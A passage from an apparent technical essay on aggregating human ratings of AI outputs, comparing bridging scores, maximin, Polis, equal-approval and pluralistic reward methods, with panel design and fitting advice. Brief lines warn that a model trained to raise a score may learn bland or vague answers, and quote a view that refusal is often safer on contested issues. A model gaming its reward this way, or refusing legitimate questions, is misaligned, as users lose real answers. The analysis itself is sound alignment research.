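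The risk of rewarding blandness is probably greater for AI responses than for notes. A note has to correct something, and raters can see when it doesn't. An answer to a question about gun control can list considerations on each side, offend nobody and still leave the user no better informed. Asking raters separately whether a response answered the question would help to expose this. Training a model to raise the score could also increase the pressure towards blandness.

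### Errors that both camps share

Bridging removes errors that only one camp makes. If both camps believe something false, a note that repeats it gets the same flat, high fitted line as a good note. Suppose 75% of each camp share a misconception and rate accordingly. A note that repeats the misconception scores 0.48 and is shown, while a correction with 25% approval scores 0.04 and stays undecided. A plain vote would make the same mistake, but readers may trust the bridging result more because opponents agreed on it.

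Agreement between the camps is better evidence that a note is accurate when the camps make different mistakes. If each camp wrongly approves one false note in five, and their errors are unrelated, both will approve the same false note 4% of the time. If their errors are identical, both will approve it 20% of the time, so requiring agreement filters out no more false notes than one camp would alone. Baxter and colleagues' argument that polarized raters tend to agree only on accurate notes is strongest on subjects where errors follow party lines.

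There is no good estimate of how often shared errors get through on X, and the accuracy check described earlier covered only notes on COVID-19 vaccines. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, told Columbia Journalism Review that some Community Notes have been inaccurate, but the proposed note that prompted her comment never passed. It wrongly said that an MSNBC video of crowds in Boston dated from 2017. Screenshots of the note spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared.

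Raters of AI responses may be more prone to shared errors, because many mistakes have nothing to do with politics. People in both camps could approve a fluent explanation with a wrong drug dose, an invented citation or a faulty line of code. Zhang and colleagues could identify mistakes that some raters caught and others missed, because those produced disagreement, but a mistake that everyone misses produces none. Adding more raters from each camp wouldn't reveal it unless some of them had the relevant expertise, and even then their few objections would barely lower the score. Finding such errors requires testing the code, checking the citation or having a specialist review the response.

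## Choosing an aggregation rule for contested model outputs

If both camps of raters make the same error, no aggregation rule can expose it. The choice of rule matters more when the camps disagree, because several rules are designed to keep a larger camp from outvoting a smaller one, and they can select different answers given the same ratings.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose 1,000 raters judge three answers to a question about raising the minimum wage. On the viewpoint factor, 600 are at +1 and 400 are at −1, and the baseline μ + i_u is 0.2, as in the earlier worked example. Answer P argues the larger camp's case, answer Q covers both cases but leans towards the larger camp, and answer R is evenly balanced.

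| | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger camp | 98% | 72% | 67% | |
| Approval in the smaller camp | 30% | 64% | 67% | |
| Approval share | 70.8% | 68.8% | 67.0% | P |
| Lower of the two camps' approval rates | 30% | 64% | 67% | R |
| Product of the two approval rates | 0.294 | 0.461 | 0.449 | Q |
| Bridging score | 0.382 | 0.415 | 0.407 | Q |

The approval share needs no information about groups. It picks P because the larger camp's enthusiasm outweighs the smaller camp's rejection.

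Maximin ranks answers by their approval rate in the group that likes them least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls this "max-min agreement" and describes it as perhaps the simplest way to rank for bridging. The rule requires each rater's group membership but ignores the sizes of the groups. It picks R because at least 67% of each camp approves of R.

The product comes from Polis, open-source software for public consultations in which participants vote on one another's statements. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes how Polis looks for groups of participants who tend to agree with each other. Polis then estimates each group's approval of a statement as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2) and multiplies the estimates together. The project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 make a group with no votes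 count as 50% instead of causing a division by zero. In the example, these additions change the products by less than 0.001.

The bridging score doesn't need a list of groups, because the program infers each rater's position from other ratings. Only Q and R reach the threshold of 0.40, and their scores are very close. With 1,000 raters, the sampling error on each score is about 0.013, so a real panel of this size couldn't reliably distinguish their scores.

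### How much one camp can make up for the other

With two camps at +1 and −1, the formula for the bridging score becomes much simpler. If a is the larger camp's approval rate and b the smaller camp's, a 60–40 panel gives

i_n = 0.435a + 0.430b − 0.173

The two weights are almost equal, so the score ranks answers by roughly the plain average of the camps' approval rates. That average is 64% for P, 68% for Q and 67% for R. The approval share uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which is why it favours P.

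A developer who already knows the camps can therefore get nearly the same ranking as matrix factorization by recruiting equal numbers of raters from each camp and taking a vote, which is easier to explain to the public. Matrix factorization is worth its extra complexity when nobody knows the camps in advance, or when raters differ in leniency. If the smaller camp approved every answer 20 percentage points less often, the model's leniency term would absorb most of the difference. Maximin and Polis have no such correction, so they favour whichever group is hardest to please.

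Q wins here under both Polis and the bridging score, but the two methods treat uneven support differently. If the smaller camp's approval of P rose from 30% to 40%, P's bridging score would be 0.425 and P would win, although most of the smaller camp would still reject it. Q would still win under Polis, since P's product would be 0.392.

Economists call this use of multiplication Nash welfare. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the products are 4 and 3, so the even distribution has higher Nash welfare. *Community by Design* (2025) calls Polis's measure "largely ad hoc" and contrasts it with the Community Notes score, which is based on regression analysis. But regression only provides a way to estimate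 the score, not a reason to decide by an average across camps. If the developer wants to avoid uneven support, the case for a product is at least as good.

Polis's result depends more on how raters are grouped. Suppose its clustering splits the smaller camp into two groups of 200, and 90% of one group and 38% of the other approve Q, while 67% of each approve R. Q's product falls to 0.246 and R's to 0.301, so R now wins even though no votes changed. The bridging score stays the same as long as both halves remain at −1. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that its measure can vary significantly with the groups.

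### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a rule for chatbots' answers to controversial questions. Under this rule, the best answer is the one with the highest approval rate among those that both sides approve at the same rate. In the example, this is R, which 67% of each side approves.

Maximin also picks R, but the two rules can differ when the list of answers is short. If another answer had 90% approval on one side and 70% on the other, maximin would pick it over R, because its lower approval figure is 70% and R's is 67%. A rule requiring strictly equal approval would still pick R, even though both sides like it less. This conflict disappears if developers can make fine adjustments to answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines the target as the point where the line of equal approval meets the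 Pareto frontier, the set of answers that nobody can improve for one side without making them worse for the other. It assumes that small changes of wording can reach nearly every point along the frontier. If so, a slightly altered version of the 90–70 answer would win equal approval above 70%, and both rules would pick the same answer.

The more important difference is that Stray asks raters whether an answer fairly represents their view, given that it may represent other views too, rather than whether they like it or agree with it. A supporter of a higher minimum wage can approve an answer that also gives the opposing case, which makes agreement among raters easier to reach and clearer in meaning. Even so, Stray expects low scores on the most heated subjects, perhaps 20% on each side, because partisans tend to see even careful reporting as biased. The rule would still return an answer, because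 it looks for the best one available and sets no fixed threshold.

Someone must decide which sides count, which Stray regards as perhaps the hardest part. The sides depend on the issue, and he suggests testing may be practical for only three to five groups. An answer about the shape of the Earth needn't normally satisfy believers in a flat Earth, but he would include their arguments if the user were one of them or if a policy debate depended on the point. Anyone who can make a fringe position look common can manipulate the cutoff for inclusion.

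*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether rules of this kind reward vague statements, since each side can read its own view into them. It used four Polis datasets and measured bridging as the lower of two groups' agreement rates. More ambiguous statements scored no higher, and in some datasets they scored lower. The paper suggests that groups may instead agree on concrete proposals. However, participants wrote those statements to make a point, and a language model trained to raise the score might still learn to write vaguely.

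### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also avoid choosing a single winner. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a weight. If 60% of raters prefer P to Q, models with 60% of the total weight should score P higher. This "pairwise calibration" needs several raters per pair but no record of their identities or groups.

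The researchers prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared gap between the models' split and the raters' split. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable, so they add models one at a time, training each on the errors that remain. On four datasets, two to four models matched the raters' splits better than any single model that always picks the majority's choice. This is a low bar, because such a model has a squared error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could predict 60%. The stronger result is that the models ranked new responses differently from one another, so they hadn't all learned the same preferences.

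The developer can then show users several answers, combine them into one, let users pick a perspective, or draw a model at random in proportion to its weight. Random selection suits stories and images, but two people who ask the same political question may get answers with opposite slants. Halpern and colleagues themselves say that calibration may be inappropriate for highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

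*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a method that keeps individual preferences separate until a final vote. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of a small set of shared components that describe how people's preferences vary. When a user asks a question, the language model drafts several answers, a jury of these personal models ranks them, and a published voting rule picks the winner. The operator can change the jury or the rule without retraining the language model, and outsiders can trace how each juror's ranking affected the result. Each new juror needs only a few comparisons, so the operator can update the jury as public opinion changes.

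In the minimum-wage example, an operator could give each camp half the seats and disclose that split. Q would then win the vote. The split is easier to see and dispute than the penalties inside a matrix factorization, but someone still has to choose it.

### What social choice theory adds

Pooling already amounts to a voting rule, a result from social choice theory, which studies how such rules turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every response, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. If the developer first reduces each split to a majority label, the ranking instead follows Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats by majority. Borda tends to favour responses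 that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, so pooling has a mild form of bridging's strength, and of its risk of blandness, without using any information about the raters' camps.

Borda scores also depend on which other outputs are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B to A, 80% prefer A to C and 65% prefer B to C. On average, B wins 62.5% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. If we add a paraphrase of C that raters treat exactly like C, A's average rises to 66.7% and B's to only 63.3%, so A takes the lead even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen.

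*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward training has this weakness and corrects it by giving less weight to responses that have many near neighbours. In a small test with one prompt and language models as raters, duplicates affected the weighted version much less than the standard one. The developer still has to define how similar two responses must be to count as neighbours.

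Approval-based rules avoid the direct form of this problem because raters judge each response by itself, but duplicates can still affect bridging indirectly. If a dataset contains fifty versions of one divisive answer, the disagreement over that answer counts fifty times in the fit and may determine the main axis. The duplicates could also change the groups that Polis finds. Developers should therefore remove near-copies before fitting the model.

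The make-up of the panel affects every rule. In the minimum-wage example, P wins on approval share only if the camp that favours it makes up more than 56.7% of the raters. R wins if that camp is below 37.5%, and Q wins in between. Maximin and Polis are unaffected by the mix only if they have good estimates for each group. The bridging score still ranks Q first with 95% of raters in one camp, provided the camps stay at +1 and −1, but Q's score drops from 0.415 to 0.285. A fixed threshold would then reject all three answers.

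Freedman shows how a jury's makeup and the voting rule interact, using simulated jurors with values meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Juries from one century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so on only one of three questions. On a question about marriage, for instance, one answer usually won under Borda and Copeland, while another won most often under plurality and instant-runoff voting, though in fewer than half of the simulated juries. The jurors' values were invented for the test, so the results don't predict what real panels would do. They do illustrate why the voting rule matters most when the jury is diverse, which is when a developer has most reason to want a jury.

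Two further results limit what any rule can achieve. First, with only one comparison per rater, no rule can distinguish a group that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split and feels strongly. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough under fairly mild assumptions, which is a reason to record who gave each rating. Second, a reward model that must generalize to new responses can violate even unanimous preferences. Researchers have constructed cases in which every rater prefers one response but a simple reward model ranks the other higher, because it fits one set of parameters to all the comparisons at once. The trained reward model therefore may not follow even a good rule for combining labels.

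### What the ratings are for

The right rule depends on why the developer consults raters, so these properties don't settle the choice. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles: raters can extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence, or exercise authority.

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne's example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Bridging would help here if raters' politics distorted their guesses about the designers' standards in opposite directions and those standards lay near zero on the viewpoint factor. The distortion is plausible, but there is no reason to expect the standards to be near zero. A company with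 a strict policy on election claims, for example, may be well to one side. Designers can also check raters' labels more directly by labeling a sample themselves and comparing the two sets than by looking for agreement between camps.

In the evidence role, ratings give the developer a reason to believe a claim. For factual claims, the classic argument for majority voting assumes that raters judge independently. If 101 independent raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if everyone in a camp votes alike, there are effectively only two votes, and the majority is right just 60% of the time. If the two camps' errors are independent of each other, the camps agree on only 52% of items, and they are right on 69% of those. Bridging therefore improves accuracy somewhat by leaving many items undecided. If one camp is better informed on a subject, relying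 on that camp or on experts may be wiser than subtracting its viewpoint.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when people reach it for incompatible reasons, a problem that Hill (2023) calls spurious consensus in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*. For example, an answer might be right only if two unrelated claims are both true. One rater thinks the first claim is 90% likely and the second 10%, and another rater thinks the reverse. Each puts the chance that both are true at 9%, so both reject the answer. But averaging their probabilities gives 50% for each claim, and therefore a 25% chance that both are true. The raters are more confident in rejecting the answer than their combined evidence justifies. Detecting this would require asking raters for their reasons as well as their ratings.

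Ratings can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example whether people find a word offensive. For this purpose, Coyne recommends a representative pool of raters and a percentage instead of a yes-or-no label. Bridging is the wrong tool here because the bridging score of 0.415 doesn't estimate the share of people who approve of Q. The 68.8% figure does, if the panel represents the population.

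In the authority role, raters settle a question because of who they are, as a legislature does, and they needn't claim to have found the correct answer. Coyne reserves this role for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no independent standard can settle. Raters gain this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to accept their decisions. The developer should also ask them the right question, such as whether the system should be able to produce a given output. Removing raters who often disagree with the result, as X's 66% filter does, would undermine the remaining raters' claim to represent the public.

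The case for bridging is strongest for contested political and moral labels. It also depends on the premise that a fair panel shouldn't decide such questions by simple majority.

### Does bridging give each camp a veto?

Critics can reject that premise. If agreement between camps is neither truth nor fairness, there seems to be no reason to let one camp block what most people want. In the 60–40 panel, 272 members of the smaller camp can keep an answer below the 0.40 threshold even if the other 728 raters all approve it. The blocking group can be far smaller in a more lopsided panel.

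Any rule that requires more than a bare majority has a similar effect. A two-thirds requirement would let any 334 raters block an answer, so in this example bridging reduces the number needed by less than a fifth. Bridging mainly changes who can block, since the 272 must come from the smaller camp. Each member of that camp also has about 1.5 times as much influence on the score as a member of the larger one, which is hard to reconcile with one person, one vote. The grant programme Gitcoin uses a compromise based on an idea Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946, in which a group's weight grows more slowly than its size. With square-root weights, the camps here would count for 55% and 45%, and Q would still win.

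A veto also favours the default answer. A chatbot still has to answer when the camps disagree, so a camp that likes the default gains by withholding approval. Agreement does not protect people outside the panel either. Two camps of citizens might both approve an answer that treats immigrants unfairly.

Majority rule is usually defended as legitimate because people who lose one vote can expect to win others. As Coyne notes, this gives them more reason to accept a loss when there are many votes on different issues. With contested labels, the same two camps often divide over item after item. If the smaller camp is 40% of the panel, that 40% loses every time, and a model trained on the results will reflect the majority's view on all those subjects. People in the smaller camp then have little reason to accept the model as a fair default for everyone. Requiring substantial support from both camps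 gives them a reason to accept it, even if they would have preferred another answer.

Stray adds that treating the sides equally expresses equal respect for the people on each side and doesn't imply that their views are equally good. This argument works better for the question he asks raters than for a question about general approval. People whose view is rare have as strong a claim as anyone to have it described fairly, but they plausibly have a weaker claim to decide what the answer concludes.

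The legitimacy argument is persuasive only if the camps are stable, the panel is representative and the question has no independent answer. It doesn't justify letting a camp block a well-established fact, and on X, accurate notes that divide the camps already tend to stay hidden. The argument supports agreement across camps in general, so a balanced jury or maximum equal approval would satisfy it as well as matrix factorization does, and either would be easier for the public to understand. If the developer sets the thresholds and penalties alone but presents the result as the public's decision, it seems less responsible for the outcome than it is, which Coyne calls misattribution.

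The simplest way for developers to reduce the veto problem without returning to a plain vote is to drop the threshold and choose the highest-scoring answer. Under the bridging score, a camp can then lower an answer's rank but can't leave the question without an answer. Under maximin or Polis's product, though, a camp that unanimously rejects an answer still pushes it to the bottom of the list.

A more principled option limits each group's veto in proportion to its size. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) builds on the proportional veto core, an idea from Hervé Moulin's work in the early 1980s. With ten candidate answers, a united 40% of voters could rule out the three they like least and a united 60% could rule out five, so at least two would remain. The guarantee covers every group of voters, including groups that no clustering method would find. The method requires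 information about how voters rank the answers, which takes more effort to collect than simple approval.

### Matching the rule to the label

Coyne's main advice is to split ratings into separate questions and treat each according to its role, instead of asking for one overall judgment. For example, who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne lets the public decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on it or refuse. That could let one camp block a true statement, so it is safer to check the facts first and then ask the panel to choose only among accurate answers.

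The table's roles for facts, taste and politics largely follow Coyne. Its roles for safety and moral labels, and its choice of rule in every row, are inferences from the arguments above.

| Kind of label | Role of the ratings | Suitable rule | When bridging helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, such as whether a drug dose is correct | Evidence about a fact | Sources or expert judgment; otherwise a majority of independent raters | When errors follow camp lines and items can stay undecided |
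| Safety, such as whether a response enables or causes harm | Evidence about harm | Specialist review, plus the lowest approval rate among the groups at risk | Rarely, because an average can hide a small group's objection |
| Taste, such as length or tone | Extension of the designers' judgment, or evidence of what users like | The designers' standard, or several reward models with a choice for users | Rarely, since users can have different styles |
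| Political, such as how to present a dispute over wages | Authority, after a factual check | Maximum equal approval, or a vote on a balanced panel | When the camps are unknown or raters differ in leniency |
| Moral, such as whether to help with a lawful but disputed act | Authority | Several answers where they can coexist; otherwise the highest bridging score with a minimum approval rate in each camp | When the model must act in one way for everyone and the same camp would otherwise keep losing |

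## Collecting and fitting ratings of model outputs

The procedure below is for labels that a developer has chosen to aggregate by bridging, and it combines tested methods with adaptations of them. X has run the rating model on notes for years, researchers have fitted similar models to comparisons between AI responses, and several teams have recruited panels and recorded who gave each rating. The adaptations are the numerical budgets and the steps for turning comparisons into a bridging score, calibrating raters on divisive items and assigning raters by inferred camp.

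### What to ask, and about which responses

The wording of the question determines what kind of agreement a high bridging score measures. "Do you prefer this answer?" encourages raters to reward conclusions they share and a style they like, so a high score means that both camps liked the answer. If the question is "Is this a fair answer, including to people who disagree with you?", raters can approve an answer whose conclusion they dislike, and a high score means that both camps accept how the answer treats the dispute. The fairness question is better for political labels, for the reasons Stray gives, while the preference question suits length and tone. A developer who needs both should ask them separately and fit a model to each set of ratings.

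Questions that seem interchangeable can get quite different answers. In the third Birdwatch survey, Wojcik and colleagues asked people whether a tweet was accurate and whether they agreed with its main claim. The answers correlated at only 0.45 among people who saw just the tweet, and at 0.29 among those who also saw the note. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap among 1,500 people who talked to language models. What participants said beforehand that they wanted from a model correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing one.

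Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. This is a sensible way to estimate popularity from a few annotators, but it doesn't suit bridging. Two annotators with opposing views who both expect a 5–5 split give the same reply, so the model can't use it to estimate either one's viewpoint.

The three-option scale from Community Notes is the tested answer format. PRISM used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which also records strength of feeling. But the leniency term in the Community Notes model corrects only for people who score everything higher, not for people who use more of the slider. Dividing each person's scores by their own spread would help, though this is an adaptation of the method. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had raters judge whether chatbot conversations were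 safe and let them reply "unsure". An "unsure" reply shouldn't automatically count as half an approval, because the rater may not know enough to judge.

The responses must also differ in ways that people disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares 21 language models with the results of its five-country survey of 15,000 people, mentioned earlier. The models' English responses leaned consistently towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Only 15% of sets of four responses sampled in the usual way included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

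The researchers then trained models to favour particular values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat the originals in only about half of comparisons, while those fine-tuned on the varied samples won around 70–90%. An AI judge chose the preferred responses and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the data but doesn't show whether people would be happier with the model.

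For bridging, each set of responses also needs some that both camps might accept, since four rival responses could make the camps look divided on every prompt. The Community Alignment dataset combined three deliberately varied responses with one default response for each opening prompt, which is a reasonable starting point.

### Overlap and budget

The model can estimate viewpoints only from responses that several people have rated. If everyone rates different responses, the data can't show whether a rater approved a response because it is good, because the rater is lenient or because the rater shares its viewpoint.

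Suppose 500 raters each judge 40 responses from a pool of 1,000. This gives 20,000 ratings, or 20 per response. The table compares these numbers with those from the Birdwatch pilot after Wojcik and colleagues removed notes and raters that fell below their minimums.

| | Minimum in the pilot | Average in the pilot | Example panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings per item | 5 | 18 (median 10) | 20 |
| Ratings per rater | 10 | 38 (median 22) | 40 |
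| Share of possible ratings present | none set | 0.5% | 4% |
| Ratings per fitted value | none set | 6.0 | 6.7 |

The average number of ratings per item is similar, but the panel's ratings are spread more evenly. Half of the pilot's notes had ten ratings or fewer, whereas a developer who assigns responses to raters can collect 20 ratings for each one.

Enough ratings to fit the model may still be too few to judge a borderline response. For example, suppose 70% of each camp would approve a response, and ten people from each camp rate it. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, the response needs 14 approvals out of 20 to reach the 0.40 threshold, and it has only a 61% chance of getting them. With 100 ratings, its chance of reaching the threshold rises to about 84%. The developer could therefore collect 15 ratings per response at first and save the other 5,000 for the 250 responses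 closest to the threshold, giving each of those 35 ratings in total.

Pay is a modest part of the cost if the responses are short. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour, and they took an average of 70 minutes to complete a survey, talk to the models and score about 46 responses each. At that rate, 500 people would cost about £5,250. But PRISM instructed its models to limit responses to 50 words. Community Alignment paid annotators $28–90 an hour, depending on country and education.

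### Recruiting and calibrating the panel

Random assignment works well if the camps are similar in size. If the smaller camp makes up only 20% of the panel, 41% of responses will get three or fewer of their 20 ratings from it. Assigning ten raters from each camp to every response would fix this, but with 100 people in the smaller camp, each would have to rate 100 responses while members of the larger camp rated 25. Recruiting similar numbers from each camp is easier, using declared politics or religion as a rough guide, and the assignments can then be adjusted once the model has estimated people's viewpoints.

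Calibration items make those estimates available early. Before the main task, everyone rates the same few responses, chosen because earlier raters split over them along the disagreement of interest. Suppose that, for each item, 80% of one camp and 20% of the other approve. Assigning each rater to the camp whose majority they match more often is then correct 94% of the time with five items and 97% with ten. With forty ordinary responses that split the camps only 60–40, the same method is correct 87% of the time.

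Choosing these questions carefully may reduce the number needed. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) picked each question to minimize uncertainty about a new user's preferences. In tests with simulated annotations, 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Having 500 people each rate ten calibration items adds 5,000 ratings, which is enough to influence the main axis. If all the items are about immigration, that axis may just reflect views on immigration. The items should therefore cover several subjects, and the developer should refit the model without the calibration items to see whether raters keep roughly the same positions. A few uncontroversial items also help check the threshold.

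The developer can then compare the inferred viewpoints with raters' self-reported groups, which are left out of the fit. If self-described conservatives and progressives mostly fall on opposite sides of zero, the axis probably reflects politics. If the axis is unrelated to any self-reported group, it more likely reflects style. PRISM's demographic questions covered religion, ethnicity and country, so anyone interested in party politics would need to add a question about it.

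Demographic groups are not necessarily camps. Aroyo and colleagues recruited their US panel across twelve combinations of age and ethnicity, and which ethnic group agreed most internally depended on the measure. They also removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Unlike X's 66% filter, these checks don't penalize raters for disagreeing with the result.

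### Fitting comparisons between responses

Many developers collect comparisons because reward models train on them. The rating equation for notes can be adapted to this form. Let q_a be the bridging score of response a, g_a its viewpoint factor and f_u the rater's viewpoint. The rater's reward for the response is μ + i_u + q_a + f_u × g_a, and putting the difference between two rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

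P(u prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(q_a − q_b) + f_u × (g_a − g_b)])

When a rater must choose between two responses, the leniency term i_u cancels because it is the same for both. This leaves the model with fewer values to estimate, but the choice doesn't show whether the rater likes both responses or finds both unacceptable.

For the same reason, adding a constant to the q of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. The fit can therefore rank the responses to one prompt, but it can't show whether the best one is good enough, and its scores can't be compared between prompts. X's threshold of 0.40 has no meaning here. A developer who needs a minimum standard can also ask raters whether the chosen response is acceptable.

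If raters pick one response out of four, the probability that they pick response A is exp(A's reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all four responses. Treating that choice as three separate comparisons would overstate the evidence.

As with notes, the data can't determine which viewpoint is neutral, so the developer has to choose where to centre f. Suppose 80% of the panel belongs to one camp. In that camp 70% prefer a to b, but in the smaller camp only 10% do. The formula works in log-odds, and these shares convert to 0.85 and −2.20.

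If zero lies midway between the camps, q_a − q_b is the average of the two camps' values, −0.67, and a neutral rater prefers b with probability 66%. If zero lies at the whole panel's average viewpoint, q_a − q_b is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.24, and a neutral rater prefers a with probability 56%. Centring f by subtracting the average viewpoint brings the result close to a majority vote when the panel is lopsided. The developer should instead find each camp's average position and set zero halfway between them.

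The bridging score also needs a heavier penalty than the viewpoint factor, as in the model for notes. Suppose only one camp, at f = 1, has compared a and b, and 90% of it prefers a. The log-odds are 2.2, but the ratings don't determine how that total splits between q and g. If the total stays at 2.2, equal penalties give q half of it, so a neutral rater would prefer a with a probability of 75%. A penalty five times as heavy on q reduces its share to a sixth, and the probability falls to 59%. The ratio of five comes from the model for notes, so using it for comparisons is an assumption.

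### What personalization models keep

Researchers already use models of this kind to personalize AI responses. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and a paper by Shenfeld and colleagues both model each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions. The pairwise formula is a special case with two functions, where q has a weight of 1 for every user and g has a weight of f_u. Bridging discards the f_u × g term, which personalization keeps.

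The differences between raters' preferences that bridging discards can be useful for personalizing answers. Shenfeld and colleagues learned reward functions from simulated preferences, then tested them on 28 volunteers. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers chose the personalized answers over GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

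*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes the version closest to bridging. It splits each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and an individual deviation. The weights can be negative, so one user can reward what another penalizes. LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so with a single reward function it can't represent opposite preferences. In that case, LoRe predicted 51% of simulated users' choices, compared with 89% for the version with negative weights. A developer adapting LoRe would need to allow negative weights.

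On real data, the individual deviations added almost nothing. Setting them all to zero changed accuracy on held-out comparisons from Community Alignment by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though the typical user had made 225 comparisons. The method can detect strong differences, since accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when the researchers planted an artificial preference in PRISM's data, with two groups wanting opposite things. They acknowledge that real differences could be weaker or take a form the model can't represent.

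This result is discouraging for bridging, because if the viewpoint term predicts nothing, there is no viewpoint effect to subtract from the ratings. But the study's model had to predict preferences from a numerical summary of each response's text. Matrix factorization has an easier task, since it fits separate values for each response and only has to predict missing ratings of responses that other people have rated.

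Their shared part is also not a bridging score, because each user counts in proportion to the number of comparisons they made. The shared part therefore leans towards the larger or more active camp. To get the best predictions, the researchers chose a penalty of 0.01 on the shared part and 10 on the deviations, the opposite imbalance to the one in Community Notes. Predictive accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to the ratio of penalties. A developer can use it to set the penalties' overall strength, but should choose the ratio for the reason X did, to make a high bridging score hard to get without support from both camps.

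Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting error in LoRe's released code. The code formatted chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Correcting the error reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. LoRe's published advantage on PRISM, 71% compared with 62.5% for a pooled model, is therefore unreliable.

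### Choosing and reading the axes

The developer chooses the number of axes by hiding two of each response's 20 ratings, fitting the model with zero, one and two axes, and comparing how well each version predicts the hidden ratings. If one axis predicts no better than none, there is no measurable disagreement for bridging to correct for.

Each version should start from the same initial values. Eldagla and colleagues found that accuracy varied by about 0.03 across random starting values but by only 0.001 across the settings they wanted to compare.

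A second axis should improve predictions by enough to justify estimating more values. In the example budget, it adds 1,500 values and reduces the ratings per value from 6.7 to 4.4. In the Birdwatch pilot, it lowered the typical held-out error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Goyal and colleagues point out that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress and that extra dimensions may fit noise when ratings are sparse. The second axis later found in notes came from a far larger dataset.

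Ratings of AI responses may need more axes than votes do. Shenfeld and colleagues found that adding reward functions improved predictions of preferences on PRISM's prompts up to about six functions, and helped little after that. But AI models supplied most of those preferences, so human preferences may need a different number.

An axis can predict ratings well without it being clear what the axis means. The simplest way to find out is to read the responses at each end, preferably several for the same prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues gave responses like these to GPT-4, which suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". This is quick, but people should check the labels. Eldagla and colleagues had two AI models write examples of the same six concepts, then compared the directions defined by each model's examples. The two directions for formatting were nearly the same, with a similarity of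 0.93 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those for repetition were slightly opposed, with a similarity of −0.25.

### What to do with undecided items

Some responses will stay below the threshold, and some pairs will have nearly equal bridging scores. If the reason is a lack of ratings, the developer should collect more. If a response has plenty of ratings from both camps and the camps still disagree, the developer has four main options.

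Dropping the item is the simplest choice and does little harm in a test set. In training data, it leaves the reward model to extrapolate from less contested prompts.

The developer can **abstain** by keeping the prompt but recording no winner, then use a written policy to decide how the model should answer. For a moral dispute, the policy might require the model to set out the main positions. This makes the developer's responsibility clear, but the panel no longer decides the outcome.

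A prompt can be sent to deliberation, where a small group from both camps reads the rival answers and the raters' reasons, then tries to write an answer that both camps could call fair. New raters judge the result. Deliberation is expensive, so it suits common or important prompts. Collecting reasons is feasible at scale, since annotators explained 44% of their choices in Community Alignment.

**Training on the split** means giving the reward model a probability instead of a winner. In the example where 70% of one camp and 10% of the other support *a*, the plain vote for *a* is 58%, but the average of the two camps is 40%. A developer who has chosen bridging should use the 40%, because the plain vote favours the larger camp's choice.

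Padmakumar and colleagues tested a different way of training on the split. Their method asks for a larger gap between two rewards when people agree. With n votes, k of them for one response, the required margin is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

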